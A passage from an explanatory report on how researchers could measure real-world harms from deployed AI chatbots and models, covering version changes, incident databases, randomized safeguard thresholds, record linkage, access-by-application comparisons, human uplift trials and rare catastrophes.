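Developers can change a model without changing its name. A six-month study of "the chatbot" may therefore average the effects of several models, which could hide the harm from one version if the others are safer.

Updates are a particular problem for the age-limit study because, after November 2025, they affect only one group's chats. Suppose the restriction cuts visits among 17-year-olds by 1%. In January the company makes its characters respond better to users in distress, which cuts visits among 18-year-olds by 0.5%. Comparing the two groups would then make the restriction's effect look half as large as it is. With a dated log of model changes, researchers could analyze the weeks before the update separately.

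Developers also often release a new model to nearly everyone on the same day. That leaves no unexposed group for comparison, and rival models are changing at the same time. Character.AI's restriction reached some countries later than others, but if the gaps were only days or weeks, they would provide far too little data on an outcome as rare as self-harm.

### Counting incidents

Public databases collect news and other reports of harm involving AI. The number of reports depends on how many people use AI, how often it harms them and how likely someone is to report the harm:

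reports = users × harm rate × chance of a report

Suppose a chatbot harms 100 of its one million users, and a tenth of the cases reach a database, making 10 reports. A year later it has two million users and the harm rate has halved, so it still harms 100 people. But lawsuits have drawn attention to these harms, and three-tenths of cases are now reported. The database receives 30 reports, although no more people were harmed and the risk to each user has fallen.

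In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues compared a public database's records of driverless-car incidents with the reports California requires companies to file. They used each source to judge what phase the problem had reached, as epidemiologists do for an outbreak. The two sources agreed barely more than chance would produce, scoring 0.062 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also found a lasting rise in risk from deepfakes after March 2022, but no mandatory records exist to confirm it.

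Incident reports are more useful for discovering kinds of harm that nobody has thought to look for. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose requiring AI companies to report a narrow set of severe events, with voluntary reporting for the rest. They warn that broad or vague requirements could discourage reporting or flood the system with poor data. Mandatory reports would depend less on news coverage, but researchers would still need the number of users to calculate a rate and a comparison group to estimate an effect.

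SB 243, a 2025 California law, requires companion chatbot companies to report data to the state on how they respond to suicidal users. More referrals to crisis services could mean that more users are in danger, or that the software has become better at detecting them. Hospital records could help distinguish these explanations.

### What developers and governments could provide

Most of the obstacles above come from how companies release products and keep records, so companies and governments could remove many of them.

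| Practice | What it would allow | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered release, in random order | Comparison of regions that have a model or safeguard with regions still waiting | Some people wait for something useful |
| Randomized safeguard thresholds | Direct estimates of what a stricter safeguard does | Some users get less protection, or more false alarms |
| Dated version logs | Separate estimates for each version of a model | Competitors learn about product changes |
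| Outage records by region and product | Studies of short losses of access, with fuller data than Wu's registry | Effects of a few hours may differ from lasting ones |
| Privacy-protecting links to health, police or fraud records | Studies limited to known users | Risk of exposing sensitive facts |

Governments could start with simpler figures. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) suggest requesting the number of users, usage by region and sector, and minutes of downtime. Usage matters because, without the share *u* in the formula above, nobody can tell whether a study that found no harm could have detected it. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that such figures can be commercially sensitive. They also ask who should pay for monitoring, because industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives.

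**Randomized thresholds.** Suppose software scores each conversation for signs of suicidal thinking, and the chatbot stops role-play and offers a crisis line when the score passes 0.8. The company considers lowering the threshold to 0.7, which would catch more people in danger but interrupt more people who are only writing sad fiction. It randomly assigns half of its accounts to 0.7 and leaves the rest at 0.8. The chatbot then treats the two groups differently only when a score falls between 0.7 and 0.8.

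If 2% of accounts ever have such a conversation, analyzing all accounts would dilute the effect fiftyfold and require about 2,500 times as much data as analyzing only that 2%. Researchers should therefore follow each account from the first time its score lands between 0.7 and 0.8. Up to that point, the software has treated both groups identically. Later scores are less suitable for choosing accounts, because the safeguard may have changed what people write.

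**Withholding a safeguard.** In that example nobody gets less protection than before, and the company is unsure which threshold is better. Randomization is much harder to defend when good evidence already shows that a safeguard prevents serious harm. Between those cases, a company that can't introduce a safeguard everywhere at once could randomize the order without adding any delay. Character.AI could have kept its deadline for ending open-ended chats but varied how quickly it reduced the daily limit beforehand. That would have tested whether a gradual ending is safer than a sudden one.

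Companies that never measure whether their safeguards work may also cause harm, by keeping ineffective ones for years or cutting people off from something that was helping them.

A company and a health agency can link their records without showing each other chats or medical records. Each uses the same secret key to convert names and birth dates into codes. An independent body then matches the codes and releases only a table of counts, such as hospital visits by month, age and earlier use of the app. It should also withhold very small counts, because a table showing one 17-year-old visitor in a small town could identify that person. Asking users for consent would protect them better, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse, and the smaller sample would make small effects harder to detect.

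### Access by application

Some developers now restrict their most capable models to approved users. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two versions of one underlying model, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

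Comparing approved with rejected applicants would be misleading, because a careful developer approves organisations it trusts. Suppose 4% of the approved organisations and 10% of the rejected ones would suffer a serious security breach within a year without Mythos. If Mythos raised the rate among approved organisations to 6%, they would still look safer than the rejected ones, so the comparison would not reveal the harm.

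The designs from earlier sections could help if the developer kept the right records. If reviewers score applications and approve those above a cutoff, researchers can compare organisations just above and just below it, after checking that nobody adjusted scores to move applicants across it. If applications go to reviewers at random and some are stricter than others, researchers can compare applicants assigned to strict and lenient reviewers, as studies of bail judges do with defendants. If more organisations qualify than the developer can serve, it can choose among them by lottery. Each method requires tracking the rejected applicants too, and they have little reason to cooperate unless they agreed to it when they applied.

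Even a fair comparison of approved and rejected applicants would cover only what happens to the applicants. If an approved user misused Mythos to attack someone, the victim would probably be outside the study. And if approved users repaired flaws in widely used software, rejected applicants would benefit too, so the comparison would understate the model's usefulness.

### Trials of how much AI helps

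Researchers can also give AI to randomly chosen people and test whether they do a task better than people without it. Specialists call these trials human uplift studies. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts about 16 such studies, all but one of them randomized trials. Six of the studies were about biology, and seven tried to assess the worst that an attacker could do with AI.

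These trials can take place before a model is released and can use harmless versions of dangerous tasks. But most are small. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. With 55 people in each group and a 30% success rate without AI, a trial could reliably detect only an increase of about 26 percentage points or more. A smaller increase could still matter a great deal if thousands of people attempted the task.

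Some of the problems the experts described also affect natural experiments. Models change during a trial, and people in the comparison group use AI anyway, which makes its effect look smaller. One expert also pointed out that a trial measures how well people use AI now, but a decision to release a model depends on how well they will use it after years of practice.

Trials and natural experiments measure different parts of the same risk:

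expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

A trial estimates how AI changes the chance of success, usually for one step of a longer task. It can't show how many people would attempt the task outside the laboratory. A natural experiment can capture all three factors at once, but only after people have come to harm, and usually without showing which factor changed. If a trial found that AI doubled novices' success at a laboratory task while a staggered release showed no rise in real attempts, both results could be right, because few people may want to try, or those who do may fail at a later step. Paskov and colleagues list natural experiments and phased rollouts among the remedies for problems with trials.

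### Harms too rare to count

Catastrophes are too rare for either method to rely on counting them. Suppose a certain kind of disaster happens once every 50 years on average, and AI doubles the rate to once every 25. By the same standard as before, detecting the change would take nearly 1,200 years of data with AI and as many without it. Studying many countries separately would not reduce the number of years needed for pandemics or other disasters that cross borders, because the countries would all share the same event.

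A period without disasters is weak evidence of safety. Ten years without one would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of almost one every three years. The record from before a new model's release may also be a poor guide to the risk afterwards, if the model can do things that earlier ones could not.

Researchers therefore have to study more frequent events that might come before a catastrophe, such as near misses, failed attacks and success at single steps of a dangerous task. Gailmard and colleagues' reporting system could collect some of these, and trials can measure others. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe from these events requires assumptions about the remaining steps. For example, if a weapon takes five independent steps and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each, the chance of completing all five is about 3%. If a trial tests one step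 and finds that AI raises the chance there to 80%, the chance of completing all five becomes 5% if AI helps with only that step, or about 33% if it helps as much with the other four.
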